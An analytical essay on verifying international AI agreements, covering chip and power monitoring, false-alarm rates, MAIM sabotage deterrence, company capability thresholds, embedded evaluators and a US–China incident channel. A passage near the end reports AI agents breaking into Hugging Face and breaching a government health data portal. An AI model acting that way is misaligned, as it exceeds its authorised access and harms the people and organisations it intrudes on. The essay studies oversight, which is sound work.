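Training a large AI model keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, and outsiders can try to measure that activity. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely independent layers for checking compliance with rules on AI work of this size. One layer uses security features in the chips themselves, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of the technology does not exist yet or still needs serious testing.

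The table covers the main methods in such proposals, together with visits by inspectors.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, broken seals, undeclared halls | Work done between visits, or in a building nobody declared |
| Records that chips keep and sign | How much computing a chip did, and perhaps which program it ran | Chips without the feature, or with security that someone has broken |
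| Network taps | The heavy traffic between chips that are training one model together | The purpose of encrypted traffic, and training methods that need less of it |
| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Heavy computing that the operator left out of its records | Whether the chips were training a model, running one or doing something else |
| Re-running a sample of the declared work | A false description of a job | Jobs that the operator never declared |
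| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, and what their managers intended | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or badly informed |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to combine several of these methods. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a full record of how it had trained each model. Inspectors would check that the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the record.

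Random sampling works surprisingly well in a declared data centre. If 1% of the chips have taken part in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That chance is almost the same whether the data centre holds 50,000 chips or 500,000. But sampling at declared sites cannot find chips that the rival keeps in an undeclared building.

Undeclared sites limit the value of adding layers of monitoring. Three independent methods that each missed 30% of violations would together miss fewer than 3%, but a secret site could evade the meters, taps and chip records all at once, as North Korea's alleged enrichment programme escaped the cameras at Yongbyon. Only the layers that depend on people, along with ordinary intelligence work, have much chance of finding such a site. Chip sales, satellite images and electricity use could help, since a building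 that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide.

### False alarms

An agreement would be worth keeping only if violations were rare, so most alarms would probably be false, as with a company's warnings of stolen model weights. Suppose that operators break the rules at 1% of 10,000 sites, and that a test flags 95% of those sites but also 5% of the compliant ones. It would flag 95 violating sites and 495 compliant ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, would be real.

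A government that retaliated automatically would therefore hit five innocent sites for every guilty one. Suppose it gains 50 by sabotaging a real violator and loses 20 by sabotaging an innocent site, because the victim takes revenge and the agreement is damaged. It would then lose about 9 on average by acting on a single alarm. Honest operators would fare worse. With a test every month and independent errors, an honest site has a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. A state that expected to be attacked over a false alarm would do better to refuse the sensors.

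A second, independent test of equal quality would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 25 of the 495 false ones. Of the sites that failed both tests, 78% would be violators, and acting against those sites would gain about 35 on average. These figures depend on the tests being independent. If an honest site fails a power-meter test because its weather forecasting draws power in a pattern that looks like AI training, it will fail a second power-meter test too, so a visit by an inspector is a better second test than another sensor of the same kind.

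The figure of 16% also depends on how common violations are. If relations had collapsed and there were violations at a fifth of sites, 83% of first alarms would be real. The defender won't know how common violations are, because it can only measure them with the same imperfect tests.

Delay is risky because a rival can keep training while inspectors arrange a visit. An automatic response may also appeal to a defender that wants to commit itself in advance. The defender could commit to demanding an inspection within days of every alarm, rather than to attacking, and reserve penalties for a rival that refuses or fails the inspection. A refusal would not prove guilt, because the rival may be protecting trade secrets, but it would be more informative than a meter reading.

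### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers expect states to respond to such alarms with sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In their account, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try.

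*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating measures, from cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (corrupting a model during training) to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. Precedents include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Deterrence of this kind would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it.

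Unlike a tripwire force, MAIM does not need soldiers' deaths to make its threat believable. A government that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage already has a strong reason to act, and a cyberattack costs it far less than an invasion would. Sabotage also destroys or delays what the rival is trying to gain, so in the threshold model it works partly by denial. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, which would be a defect in a tripwire.

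#### Where is the line?

A bid for AI dominance would be harder to recognise than the launch of a nuclear missile. It would probably look like a series of training runs, each somewhat larger or cleverer than the last, and the rival would have a commercial explanation for every one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry particularly about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves. The worry is sensible, but companies are handing research over to AI systems gradually, so there is no obvious place to draw a line.

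A vague line can deter a rival, which may stay well back if it doesn't know where the line is. Schelling's threats that leave something to chance work this way, but they work less well against small steps. Suppose that dominance is worth 50 to the rival and that it advances in 25 steps worth 2 each, with a loss of 40 if it triggers an attack. By the earlier formula, it will take any step that it thinks has less than about a 4.8% chance of triggering one. If each step in fact carries a 2% chance, the threat won't deter the rival from taking any of them, and the chance of an attack somewhere along the way is about 40%.

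In 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised the related objection that MAIM has an observability problem. Spies might miss a breakthrough or report one that hadn't happened. Rivals might then attack a safety-seeking state over a project that threatened nobody, while a determined state finished its work in secret.

A state may correctly assess a rival's capabilities and still not know its intentions. The same computers can serve a chatbot to millions of customers or train its successor, and a government may push ahead because it wants to dominate or because it fears that its rival will. Sabotage can be ambiguous too. If a state blames a software fault for a training run that its rival sabotaged, it loses some time but learns nothing about the line it crossed. If it mistakes an ordinary failure for sabotage, it may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

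*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but describes how MAIM could break down. Better surveillance and security may eventually make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". Even before then, a state that sees its rival's defences improving has a reason to use sabotage while it still works.

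Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. They say they are describing incentives that states already have and suggesting how to build a stable arrangement from them, much as Cold War strategists analysed nuclear deterrence without calling for nuclear war. In an August 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja similarly argued that states would be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone proposed a regime for it.

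This is a fair answer to the charge of warmongering, but it doesn't deal with the vague line, which is a problem for MAIM both as a description and as a policy. The paper's suggestions of a clear escalation ladder and inspections to show which projects are harmless would help, but they require the two rivals to agree on a lot, and a state that could secure such an agreement might have less need to threaten sabotage.

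### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The word "tripwire" has another meaning in AI policy. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, used "tripwire capabilities" for abilities that should require a developer to have particular safeguards in place before it goes further. Several AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies. These thresholds bind only the developer and carry no threat to anyone else. The company also judges whether it has crossed its own threshold, unlike a rival facing a tripwire force.

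Anthropic's experience this autumn shows how hard that decision can be. One threshold in its policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in a published document about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

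METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the question with access to a great deal of private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the study found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Whether a company this close to a doubling has reached it could depend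 on how its speed is measured.

If people with internal data and interviews can't agree on whether a company has crossed a written threshold, a foreign intelligence service will struggle to tell whether the company has crossed an unwritten one. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

A threshold can still influence the company that set it. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. It had also put off the initial training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended. These delays are significant in an industry where leading American companies are often a few months apart. But Anthropic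 can shorten its self-imposed wait, and investors who bought its shares this month may want it to.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised them "employee-like access" at his company. The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Earlier that month, the two companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and one of the sources said the company's position had softened by 8 October.

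OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table gives the terms for five of the arrangements at the two companies. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

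| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and most internal systems, but not customer data or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
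| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, to look for models that work against their developers | Two reports, with OpenAI able to request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Controls its own report, but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Will publish what it learns as the work continues |

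METR's work at OpenAI will start with the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its staff. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of evaluators but also concludes that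 OpenAI has not met its commitment.

All of these evaluators can raise an alarm, but a rather quiet one. The October study, which was separate from the September pledge, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and it applies even more strongly to inspectors from a rival state.

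A company that shut out evaluators such as METR and Transluce would at least have to do so openly, which would send a signal somewhat like the expulsion of inspectors. METR can object publicly to a redaction, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

Embedded evaluators lack a commitment that anyone will act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Amodei has proposed a law that would partly address this. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require independent testing and let regulators block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if they judged the risks unacceptable. An evaluator's report could then trigger a response that the company didn't control.

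Such a law would make American companies answerable to their own government but would do less to reassure a foreign one. The companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual members of Transluce's team. Beijing would have little reason to trust these evaluators, just as Washington would have little reason to trust evaluators picked by a Chinese company.

### The US–China incident channel

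The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel does not seem to be operating yet. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

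Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

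The channel could be most useful just after an alarm. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A phone call can provide further evidence, but only weak evidence, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. A warning sent before the victim had noticed anything would be more convincing, because an attacker would rarely want to give one.

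A government can send such a warning only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

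Both of those are identifiable events, but a rival's steady progress towards more powerful AI isn't one, and a channel for incidents would give neither government a reason to report it.
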